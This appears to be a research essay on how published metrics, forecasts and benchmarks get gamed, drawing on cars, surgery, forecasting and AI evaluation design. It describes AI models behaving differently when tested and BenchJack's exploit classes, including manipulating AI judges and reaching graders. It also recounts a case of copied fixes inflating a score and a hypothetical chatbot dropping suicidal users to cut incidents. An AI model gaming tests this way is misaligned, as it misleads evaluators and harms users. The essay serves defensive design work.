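Cars provide much better evidence, because their ratings are public. The US "gas guzzler" tax adds $1,000 to the cost of a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing to one rated at 22.5. The tax rises in steps of one mile per gallon, reaching $7,700 for cars rated below 12.5. Over 12,000 miles, a car rated at 22.5 uses about 2.4 gallons less fuel than one rated at 22.4. If a carmaker sells 20,000 cars of one model, raising its rating from 22.4 to 22.5 avoids $20 million in tax.

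*Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) examined the decimals of fuel-economy ratings. If carmakers ignored the cutoffs, about as many ratings should end in .4 as in .5. Instead, the study found too few cars just below the cutoffs and too many just above them. Carmakers had adjusted their designs precisely enough to qualify for the better treatment. The same pattern appeared when the rating affected only the figure on the window sticker, which is rounded to the nearest whole number.

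This carries over quite well to compute thresholds. A developer can choose its training compute as precisely as a carmaker can adjust fuel economy, and it knows the total before it releases the model. The sticker result also suggests that letter grades may influence companies even with no law behind them, if companies can predict their grade. But a carmaker knows how much tax it would save, whereas the cost of complying with an AI law is uncertain and may be small compared with the value of a better model. Sallee and Slemrod's result makes it plausible that developers near a threshold would stay below it, but it can't show how many would.

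### Strengthening only the side that gets tested

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those models then earned the top rating, "good".

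That year the Institute crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had a good rating on the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating there. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated "poor", because the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's side than into the driver's. The Institute began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating.

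Carmakers had some reason to start with the driver's side, since many cars carry a driver but no front passenger, and drivers did get real protection. But a buyer who assumed the rating applied to the whole car would have been wrong about the front passenger's protection.

An AI developer can do much the same if it knows which situations a safety test covers. For example, it might train a model to refuse dangerous requests in English but neglect other languages. The untested situations are harder to identify than the untested side of a car, because nobody can list every situation in which people will use a model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*.

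### Surgeons who choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can often see risks that the state's formula leaves out. For example, the formula might put a patient's chance of dying at 4% when the surgeon thinks it is 8%. If she is right and operates on 100 such patients, about 8 will die instead of the predicted 4, and her adjusted death rate will be twice what it should be. She can protect her rating by turning these patients away.

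*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital costs in the year before surgery, a measure of how ill they had been, fell by about 4–5%. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, and the extra operations went mainly to healthier patients.

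The report cards helped match sicker patients with hospitals better suited to treat them, but overall they led to higher spending and worse health, especially among the sickest patients. The gaming harmed people as well as misleading them. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their study covers only a few years after publication of the report cards began.

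A developer can improve its safety rating by avoiding difficult cases if the rating depends on what happens in real use, as with the safety incidents that the AI Safety Index now counts. It can't do this on a fixed benchmark, where every model gets the same questions. For example, a company could reduce its incidents by having its chatbot end any conversation with a user who mentions suicide. Its record would improve even if some of those users then got no help.

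## How can a publisher predict the reactions before release?

Before publishing surgeons' death rates, New York and Pennsylvania could have asked a few heart surgeons which patients they would start turning away. A publisher of AI forecasts or scores can do something similar. The procedure below combines steps from several sources. There is evidence for some of the steps, but there seems to be no published test of the whole procedure.

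1. List the decisions that the number will feed. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, interviewed 21 forecasting experts. One had seen people so fascinated by producing forecasts that they gave little thought to how others would use them.
2. List who gains or loses from each decision. The adversarial form of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe needs a party with its own aims, and this step finds the candidates.
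3. For each of them, write down what they could do (the lever), what it would cost, what they would gain and how likely they are to get caught. The contamination game in *Gaperon* has the same ingredients. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, suggests grading every assumption as documented, inferred or merely asserted.
4. Find each actor's best response, meaning the action with the highest payoff given what the others have done or announced. You can calculate it, simulate a market of developers, have people act it out or, for a benchmark, get someone to attempt it.
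5. Recompute the forecast or ranking as if everyone had responded that way. This is the 1954 idea of a forecast that is still right after people have reacted to it.
6. Revise the number, the question or the scoring, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the reactions stop changing the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, do this for benchmarks by alternating attacks and repairs.
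7. Choose whether to publish the number, make it conditional, publish something coarser, delay it or withhold it. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues ask how the likely harm from publishing a forecast differs from the likely harm from not publishing it.

Janssen would give this work to people who didn't write the plan, and wouldn't let those who did edit the findings. That is sensible, but his essay is about business strategy, and he concedes that there is little systematic research on this use of red-teaming (having people look for ways to exploit something before its release).

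### A worked case

Under an invented law, a developer must put a model through a security audit before selling it if the model's 50% time horizon on an official test is 40 hours or more. Only one developer is close to building such a model. In January, a forecasting group estimates a 70% chance that this developer will have a capable enough model by June, and it plans to publish 70% as the chance that a model will reach 40 hours on the June test. The regulator will use the forecast to decide how many auditors to hire.

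| Actor | Lever | Cost | Payoff | Chance of detection | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Submit a version with less thinking time, which falls short of 40 hours | $6 million in sales, because of the lower score | Avoids an audit that would cost $30 million in fees and delays | 0–40%, with a $50 million fine | Hold back if the forecast is high |
| Investor | Buy shares in auditing firms before the forecast comes out | A loss if nobody reacts to it | A higher share price | Low, if a friend supplied the forecast | Try to get an early copy |
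| Rival government | Speed up its own AI programme | Money, and less care over safety | A better chance of finishing first | Moderate, but nobody can fine it | Hurry if the date is earlier than it expected |

The investor's trades don't affect the June test, and the rival government can't catch up by then. The group uses those two rows to decide how to release the forecast, and the developer's row to revise the forecast itself.

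For simplicity, suppose the chance that auditors are in place by June equals the published forecast p, and that nobody enforces the law without them. The developer has to submit a version before it knows whether they will be there. On average, holding back saves it 30p million dollars and costs it 6 + 50d million, where d is the chance of detection.

If d is 20%, holding back costs the developer $16 million. At a forecast of 70%, it saves $21 million, so the developer submits the weaker version and no model passes. At any forecast below 53%, the developer submits the full version and the chance of a pass is 70%, so no forecast is accurate, as in the social-distancing example.

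But the group doesn't know d. Say it considers every value from 0 to 40% equally likely. For forecasts between 20% and 87%, a developer with a capable model then holds back with probability (30p − 6)/20, and the real chance that a model passes is

r(p) = 0.7 × (1 − (30p − 6)/20) = 0.91 − 1.05p.

Publishing 70% brings the real chance down to 17.5%. If the group publishes 17.5% instead, the developer has no reason to hold back and the chance returns to 70%. The accurate forecast is 44%, which the group can find in two steps by moving its forecast only halfway towards each new result.

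This answer depends heavily on the range for d, which is a guess, whereas the law sets the fine and earlier releases give some idea of the lost sales. If every value of d up to 80% were equally likely, the accurate forecast would be 53%. The group might do better to publish a range of 35–60%. If the regulator reads that as the midpoint, 47.5%, the real chance is 41% under the first assumption about d and 56% under the second, both within the range.

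Besides accuracy, the regulator cares whether an audit happens. That requires a model to pass and the auditors to be in place, and the group's choice affects both. For the last row below, we assume that without a forecast the regulator would have relied on its own guess of 20%.

| The group's choice | Auditors in place | A model passes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish 70% | 70% | 17.5% | 12% |
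| Publish 44% | 44% | 44% | 20% |
| Withhold | 20% | 70% | 14% |

Publishing the accurate forecast works best here, but it leaves only a 20% chance of an audit because the developer can avoid one cheaply. If inspections raised the chance of detection to 50%, holding back would cost the developer $31 million on average, more than the audit. The developer would then submit its full model, the group could accurately forecast 70%, and the chance of an audit would rise to 49%. The regulator would learn more from separate forecasts with and without inspections than from a single figure of 44%.

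### Role-players against game theorists

All of this assumes that the developer does what the calculation predicts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting what people will do. Green gave everyone the same descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a steel company's quarrel over an investment, with the same lists of possible decisions. Some participants, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who analyse strategic choices mathematically, also made predictions. Other participants, again mostly students, took roles in the conflict and acted it out, usually for an hour or less, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast.

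Some critics thought the conflicts might have been a poor fit for game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reused five of the six conflicts and added three of the kinds that game theorists had chosen to analyse.

| Method | Correct, six conflicts | Correct, eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 27% | 28% |
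| Unaided judgement | 28% | 31% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Role-playing | 64% | 62% |

On the three new conflicts alone, game theorists were right 39% of the time and role-players 63%. Game theorists with more experience did no better than the others. Green got the right answer for seven of the eight conflicts by combining several role-plays of each. He also asked 77 people interested in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players, so a publisher who went by reputation would probably hire game theorists, the less accurate group.

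The game theorists may have been capable of better predictions. Green contacted 558 people for the first study and got predictions from 21, who weren't paid and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Economics students rated their explanations from 0 to 10 for evidence that they had applied game theory, and the average was 2.2. The study therefore tested game theorists' quick answers more than game theory itself. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) argues that the design favoured the game theorists and that role-playing's real advantage is probably larger. But Armstrong has worked with Green on this research and supplied much of the role-playing data, so his view isn't independent.

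Game theorists did beat role-players on one conflict, by 84% to 76%. A drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, with nobody representing the consumers. A developer deciding privately whether to game a score is in a similar position, because it weighs what it would gain and lose without having to bargain with anyone. A calculation may be good enough for that decision, while role-playing may be better for a dispute between a developer and a regulator. But this is only one conflict, and the two methods' results were close.

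The easiest alternative is to ask yourself what you would do in the other person's place. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) tested this on nine conflicts. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 28% for random choice. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. In 25 experiments by Nicholas Epley and colleagues, 2,816 people tried to predict what others thought, felt or preferred. Imagining the other person's perspective never made them more accurate, according to ACCA's *A matter of perspective*.

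This is a problem for anyone who fills in a table like the one above alone, since much of that work is imagining what somebody else would do. Role-playing takes relatively little time. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict would take the equivalent of about 50 hours of expert time, including 40 hours to write the description.

The 62% is probably too optimistic for this use, however. His participants chose from short lists of decisions that always included the right one, while a publisher has no such list and a developer might react to a forecast in a way that nobody has thought of. Also, none of the conflicts involved a reaction to a published number.

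### Wargames

Organisations that run role-plays don't always believe the results. Contact Energy, a New Zealand power company, had its executives play the managers of rival generators before a new electricity market opened. Green recounts that the company ignored the exercise because the executives behaved so differently from how they expected the real market to behave, and that it later regretted this. Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) describes how senior American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam and found that a limited campaign would fail. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. People retell stories like these because the role-play turned out to be right, so we can't use them to judge how often such exercises are wrong.

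In wargames of AI scenarios, players act as AI companies and governments. *AI 2027* drew on wargames, among other methods. Organisers can discover moves they had missed, or find that two players understand a rule differently. But there seems to be no published comparison of what players did in an AI wargame with what real companies or governments later did, so nobody knows how well such games predict. Green could score his role-plays because the conflicts were already over. Organisers of AI wargames could build a similar record by having players act out events a few months away, such as companies' responses to the next edition of a safety index, and recording the moves to compare with what happens.

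### Premortems

In a premortem, a project leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, the team collects the reasons one at a time, and the leader uses them to improve the plan. A forecasting group could imagine that it is July and its forecast has done more harm than good.

Supporters often say that a premortem makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for an outcome. In *The premortem*, Collins traces the figure to a 1989 study in which people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. The study didn't measure how good the reasons were.

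The most relevant evidence is a 2016 experiment that Collins also describes. Teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which surprises had occurred. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a premortem found more risks that a panel judged both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the surprises that had occurred. *Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) compared premortems with asking people for the worst case and found no significant difference in the number of reasons and solutions they gave.

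Most other studies measure confidence. In one with 178 students, a premortem lowered confidence in a pandemic plan about twice as much as listing the plan's disadvantages did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also found a drop in confidence, and groups did no better than individuals. Lower confidence helps only people who were too confident. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) failed to reproduce an earlier finding that students cured their overconfidence about an exam by listing reasons they might do badly.

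*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results or set themselves goals. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A forecasting group might likewise blame dishonest developers and overlook its own badly worded question, so it could ask everyone for at least one cause of failure that it could fix itself.

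None of these studies gives an accuracy figure comparable to the 62% for role-playing. Premortems seem useful for adding levers to the table in step 3, but there is little reason to trust them for estimating how likely anyone is to use a given lever.

### Attacking a benchmark before release

Benchmark publishers can get much better evidence, because they can test whether an attack raises the score. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that it had attacked eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's program scored 73% on OSWorld, about 98% on GAIA, and at or very near 100% on the other six, without solving a single task.

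The same team then built BenchJack, an AI system that audits benchmarks. It works out how a benchmark grades answers, looks for known types of flaw, and tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. It has to run the benchmark the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during the test. Without these rules, an attack would show only that someone with full control of the grading computer can change the grades.

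Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them, including OSWorld, where the April attack had reached only 73%. A publisher who had stopped after that first attack would have underestimated the problem. The flaws fall into eight classes:

| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can alter the environment in which the grader works |
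| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs or interprets material that the agent controls |
| Manipulation of an AI judge | Text in an answer influences the judge's verdict |
| Weak text matching | Expected words earn marks without the substance |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Something easier than the task earns full marks |
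| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on reports that the agent can influence |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how vulnerable it is, because most flaws affect either one task or all of them. Isolation failures were less numerous than some other classes of flaw, but they and misplaced trust in the agent's output were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores. Wang and colleagues also turned the eight classes into a 30-question yes-or-no checklist for benchmark designers, which includes trial attacks before release.

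Repairs often failed. After one round, almost none of the original attacks still worked, but BenchJack found so many new ones that only four of the repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. The benchmarks that stayed secure had kept the agent well separated from the grader from the start, which is hard to add later. On the four most secure benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

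Zero means only that this attacker found nothing more. The same AI coding tool, Claude Code, powered both the attacks and the repairs, so a different attacker might find something it missed. Repairs can also make a grader reject correct solutions, so a publisher should rerun some known correct ones after each round.

The attacks show that cheating was possible, but they don't measure how much of any published score came from it. Wang and colleagues mention a real case, in which the developer of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, although the model had copied the fixes for about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Such flaws are much easier to deal with before release, because a later repair makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

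A publisher of safety ratings could run a similar test by asking a small team to earn the highest grade for an imaginary company without making it safer. If the team succeeds by writing policies that nobody would have to follow, the publisher knows to change the indicators that rewarded those policies.

### Publishing or withholding

A forecaster who expects a harmful reaction can keep the forecast private, but outsiders then can't find its mistakes. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues note that much information about forecasts stays inside organisations, which makes the forecasts hard for anyone else to contest. Mistakes can be expensive. They cite a Google data scientist who said that flawed forecasts contributed to the collapse of the retailer Target in Canada, where it lost $2.1 billion and closed 133 stores.

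Withholding a forecast also gives an advantage to anyone who has seen it. In the worked case, suppose the public shares the regulator's guess of 20%, and a contract that pays $1 if the model passes costs 20 cents. If the group withholds its forecast, the real chance of a pass is 70%, so an employee who buys 10,000 contracts for $2,000 can expect to receive $7,000. The developer doesn't need the forecast because it knows what its own model can do, but the regulator is left uninformed.

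Showing the forecast only to a few trusted readers, or selling it, creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Citrini's founder said he would have sold the 2028 memo if he had foreseen the reaction. A short delay is fairer if nobody outside the group sees the forecast in the meantime and everyone gets it at the same time, preferably while markets are closed.

Withholding makes more sense when publication would itself cause the harm and readers could do little to prevent it, as with a forecast that would start a run on a sound bank. The case for it is weak when others can easily work out the same thing. Wang and colleagues made BenchJack public, so developers who want to cheat can use it as well as benchmark designers. But models already find flaws in benchmarks by themselves, and keeping the tool secret would mainly have hindered the people trying to fix them. When someone finds a particular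 flaw, it makes sense to tell the benchmark's maintainers first and publish the details once they have had time to fix it.

No study seems to have compared what happened after published forecasts with what happened after similar ones that were withheld, so a publisher has to rely on judgement, which may be biased. It might withhold a forecast that would embarrass a funder, or keep ten forecasts private and later reveal the three that came true, which is best-of-N selection again. To prevent this, the publisher could give an outsider a dated copy of every forecast, including the withheld ones, to publish after the event. Anyone could then check the publisher's whole record, although it would be too late to correct mistakes in the withheld forecasts.

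## Which test and scoring designs are hard to game?

A publisher who has worked out how developers will react to a test can still change the test. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who worked on several of the designs below, thinks AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He and others treat the problem as what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which the designer announces the rules and developers then choose their best responses. The designer should choose the rules that give the most accurate results after developers have responded, even if other rules would be more accurate when developers don't respond.

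Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues applied this idea in *Strategic Classification* (2015) to machine-learning systems that make decisions about people, who may change their data to get a better result. Course slides by de Castro and Patel, also titled *Strategic Classification* (2026), give an example in which a school admits children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well, and parents respond by buying books.

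Suppose a place at the school is worth $205 to a family and a book costs $10, so a family will buy up to 20 books to get in. If the school wants families that would otherwise own at least 50, it should require 70. A family with 50 books will buy the other 20, but a family with 49 won't, because it would have to spend $210. The school now admits the families it wants, but some of them have to spend $200 to get in. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this cost the social burden and proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution can become more accurate only by increasing the burden. Likewise, a benchmark whose pass mark assumes that everyone trains for the test forces honest developers to train for it too.

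Keeping the cutoff secret can cause more errors. If families wrongly think it is 60, those with 50 to 59 books will stop buying at 60 and those with 60 to 69 will buy none. The school will then reject all of them, although it wanted to admit them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which publishing the rule is better.

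### Benchmark design as a game

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model a benchmark as a game between one designer and several developers. Each developer's model has a true ability, which the other developers know but the designer doesn't. Developers can raise their scores by training on tasks like those in the test, and their rewards depend only on their rank. The main assumptions are:

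- With equal test-specific training, the abler model scores higher.
- Each extra bit of training helps no more than the one before, and scores eventually level off.
- Catching up with an abler model doesn't get easier as the target score rises.
- Each extra bit of training costs at least as much as the one before.

Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium (where no developer could gain by changing only its own choice), no developer does extra training for the test, and the ranking follows true ability. But there is no equilibrium if any developer can overtake the model just above it for less than the higher place is worth.

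Suppose first place is worth $10 million, and the weaker of two developers can take it by spending $1 million on training for the test. If neither trains, the weaker one gains by training. The stronger one then gains by training just enough to retake the lead. Once the stronger one has trained so much that catching up isn't worthwhile, the weaker one does better to stop spending. But then the stronger one could have saved its money too, and if it does, the weaker one gains by training again.

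Chen and colleagues say that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium, but their proof works only if overtaking a rival takes little enough effort, and they didn't measure how much real developers value a higher rank. The condition is most plausible when the leading models are nearly tied. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis leaves out chance errors in scores and assumes that developers know how good their rivals are.

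In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) study developers who want to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. With this goal, a small improvement brings a small reward instead of a sudden jump in rank. An equilibrium exists if the returns to investment diminish fast enough. Developers with similar methods end up with similar models, while those with different strengths may specialise.

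This model assumes that all investment produces real ability, so it can't show how much gaming a leaderboard causes. Raman and colleagues also looked at data from the Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. Developers improved most in categories where they lagged behind but kept some of their own strengths, and the top of the leaderboard became more crowded. Crowding makes it easier to overtake a rival, and in Chen and colleagues' analysis, developers have the most reason to train for the test when overtaking is easy.

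### Giving every model equal practice

The designer can make it harder for one model to overtake another by giving every model the same test-specific training before scoring it. Chen and colleagues call this "tune-before-test". It works because a little extra training hardly helps a model that has already had a lot.

They tried equal practice with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Without equal practice, one model could overtake the next with only 18 extra training steps of eight examples each. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. That figure comes from extending a fitted curve more than a hundred times beyond the measured range, so it shows little more than that the number is very large. The experiment also used models from a single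 family and treated size as true ability. But equal practice can matter across families too, since it almost erased the newer models' lead in the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

The designer has to pay to train every model and needs permission to do so, which companies that keep their models private may refuse. Testing models after equal practice may also measure how well they learn from practice, whereas customers buy them without it. And equal practice wouldn't reliably remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the actual answers, because practising similar questions doesn't give the other models those answers.

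### Limiting feedback with the Ladder

Even if the answers are secret, a developer can learn about them from its scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports an exact score for each attempt. The developer submits 400 sheets of random answers. About half score slightly above 50% by luck, and it reverses every answer on the rest to bring them above 50% too. If it then answers each question by majority vote among the 400 sheets, it gets about 69% right on this test but would still get only 50% on a new one.

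Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed an algorithm that tells participants about a new result only when it clearly beats their previous best. It works as follows, if we measure success by the percentage of correct answers:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 percentage point.
2. The organiser scores a participant's first submission, rounds the score to the nearest step and publishes it.
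3. The organiser scores each later submission privately and compares it with the participant's published score.
4. If the new score is higher by more than one step, the organiser rounds it and publishes it.
5. Otherwise, the published score stays the same and the participant learns nothing else.

If five submissions score 70.2%, 70.6%, 69.0%, 71.9% and 72.4%, the participant sees 70, 70, 70, 72 and 72. With a step of 3 points, the first random sheet in the cheating example would probably appear on the leaderboard at 51%. Only about one sheet in 200 would then beat 54%. After that, a sheet would have to beat 57%, and fewer than one in 100,000 would. The cheat would learn far too little for her majority vote to work.

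Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder stays accurate even when participants base each submission on earlier results, and tested it against attacks and on submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle. But the guarantee requires a lot of data, because the error limit shrinks with the cube root of the number of test questions. Halving the limit takes eight times as many questions. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced this to a little under six times with a randomised version. Participants can also open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about ten times as much.

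The Ladder also hides small but real improvements from honest participants. It works only if the organiser alone can score submissions, and it does not stop participants from training on similar tasks.

### Taking luck out of the top score

A publisher can make best-of-N selection less rewarding by reducing the chance errors in scores or correcting for them. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes adjusting each score for the luck expected at its position, and grouping models into tiers when the data can't distinguish them. However, tiers give a developer just below a cutoff more to gain from a few extra points. Using more tasks also reduces chance errors, but halving the winner's expected inflation takes about four times as many.

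If AI models judge the answers, the publisher can average the verdicts across several judges and prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, averaging over five prompts and three judges reduced the gain from picking the best of 27 tries from 56 points to 32, compared with 45 for human voters. With the number of votes a model typically has at launch, the projected gains are 41 points without averaging, 7 with averaging and 10 with human voters. Averaging helps because a developer can't choose a single judge or prompt.

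*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines a scoring rule meant to counter developers that enter many similar models. Each developer ranks its own models, and no model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it. If a developer has to rank 27 identical copies before anyone votes, a lucky score for the twentieth copy doesn't help, because that copy can't score higher than the first.

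But this rule gives some developers a reason to lie about which of their models is better. Suppose a company has a strong private model and a slightly weaker open one, and can realistically hope to win only a separate ranking of open models. If it honestly ranks the private model first, an unlucky score for that model could drag the open one down. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* therefore considers a version that overrides the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to tell which model is better.

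### Private and refreshed tasks

A publisher can keep its test tasks private, or replace them often, so that developers can't train on the ones they will be scored on. The benchmark LiveBench, for example, adds new tasks every month. Developers can still practise on similar tasks, however, and adding new ones takes a lot of work. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, notes that the benchmark collection HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

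*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how private test sets might affect a whole market. The simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four kinds of funder, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 simulated months, during which developers decide how to spend their money, receive scores on up to 13 benchmarks, and gain or lose customers. AI models make the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

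For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. In the runs with AI decision-makers, replacing public tests with private ones narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning).

The gap can widen when a private test measures a slightly different mix of skills. Suppose a medical test is supposed to be 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and a model scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning. Its overall score is 57. If the private version is half knowledge and half reasoning, the score rises to 60, although the model is no more useful to doctors.

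This is also why the simulation is weak evidence about whether secrecy discourages gaming. When the private tests measured exactly the same mix of abilities as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and developers' actual abilities hardly changed. Dave and colleagues themselves chose the skills, customers' needs and hidden differences between tests, and they present the results as hypotheses, not as predictions about a real market. The results do suggest that a publisher should check that its private questions measure the same thing as its public ones.

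### Random tests

A publisher can also announce everything it might test and then test only some of it. Suppose a safety test can cover only two of ten kinds of harmful request. A developer gains $5 million for each tested kind its model refuses, and training the model to refuse a kind costs $0.8 million. If the publisher announces the two kinds in advance, the developer trains for only those two. If the publisher instead draws them at random after training has ended, each kind has a 20% chance of being tested. Training for a kind then brings in $1 million on average, which is more than it costs, so the developer trains for all ten.

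But if training costs $1.5 million for each kind, the random test gives the developer no reason to train for any of them, while announcing two kinds would still get it to train for those two. The economist Edward Lazear made this argument in 2006 by comparing exams with speed traps. With very few police, announcing where they are at least slows drivers on those roads, but if there are enough police or fines are high enough, keeping the locations secret slows drivers everywhere.

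A publisher can reveal all the tasks but hide how much each one counts. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer in which an employer hides the weights that determine workers' rewards. Truong and colleagues' own model covers tasks that the publisher doesn't know about. A developer that can't tell which tasks the publisher knows about has a reason to prepare for anything that might come up. But if it correctly guesses that the test is narrow, it will prepare narrowly.

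Each test also gives away something about the next one. In the model, the limit on how much society can lose from this learning grows in proportion to

kt/(kt + N),

where k is the number of tasks revealed in each round, t is the number of rounds and N is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks, ten rounds of one task each bring the limit to about 2% of its maximum, while ten rounds of 32 tasks bring it to 44%. But a score based on one task has a chance error almost six times as large as a score based on 32, so the publisher has to trade accuracy now against secrecy later.

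The publisher can reduce the damage by repeatedly adding tasks it had neglected. In a simulation based on data from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, this eventually brought the losses back down. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and correcting the selection slowly. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do this by default. This evidence also comes from a model, not from real developers.

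### Giving less weight to scores that are easy to inflate

Suppose the true abilities of different models have a standard deviation of 10 points. A buyer sees a model that scores 20 points above average and has to guess how much better it is. If she guesses 20 points, she gives the score a weight of 1, and if she guesses 10, she gives it a weight of 0.5. The more weight buyers give the score, the more developers gain by gaming it, and some will game it more than others. If the differences due to gaming have a standard deviation of 10w points at weight w and are unrelated to ability, the buyer's average squared error is

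100(1 − w)² + 100w⁴.

The first part comes from ignoring some of the real differences between models, and the second from mistaking gaming for ability. At w = 1, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 10 points, which is no better than ignoring the test.

A buyer who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest results will settle at about 0.68, with a typical error of 5.6 points. The best weight is lower, about 0.59, with a typical error of 5.4 points. In 2022, the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik argued more generally that a decision-maker should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than the data seem to justify, because people will then manipulate the data less.

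The commitment is hard to keep. At a weight of 0.59, developers game less and the scores become more reliable, so the buyer is tempted to raise the weight to 0.74. If developers expect her to do that, they will game more again. In this example, most of the benefit comes from ordinary discounting, and the extra commitment improves accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The publisher of a safety index could apply the same idea by giving companies' own statements less weight than facts that outsiders can check. But real differences would then count for less too. At a weight of 0.59, a developer whose model really is 20 points better would get credit for only about 12.

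### How many tasks a developer has to rig

Most large benchmarks combine the results of many tasks, and the way they do it affects how easily a developer can take first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats each task as a voter that ranks the models. Training on a task's test data is then like bribing that voter to put your model first. The study compares four ways to count the votes:

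- The arithmetic mean ranks models by their average score.
- The median ranks them by their middle score.
- Mean win rate ranks them by the share of rivals they beat, averaged over all tasks.
- Pairwise majority puts a model first if it at least ties with each rival on half the tasks or more.

Suppose the developer of model D wants to overtake models A, B and C on a three-task benchmark, and training D on a task's answers raises its score on that task to 100.

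| Model | Maths | Coding | Law | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 76 | 77.3 |
| B | 78 | 74 | 74 | 75.3 |
| C | 76 | 72 | 72 | 73.3 |
| D | 40 | 70 | 70 | 60.0 |

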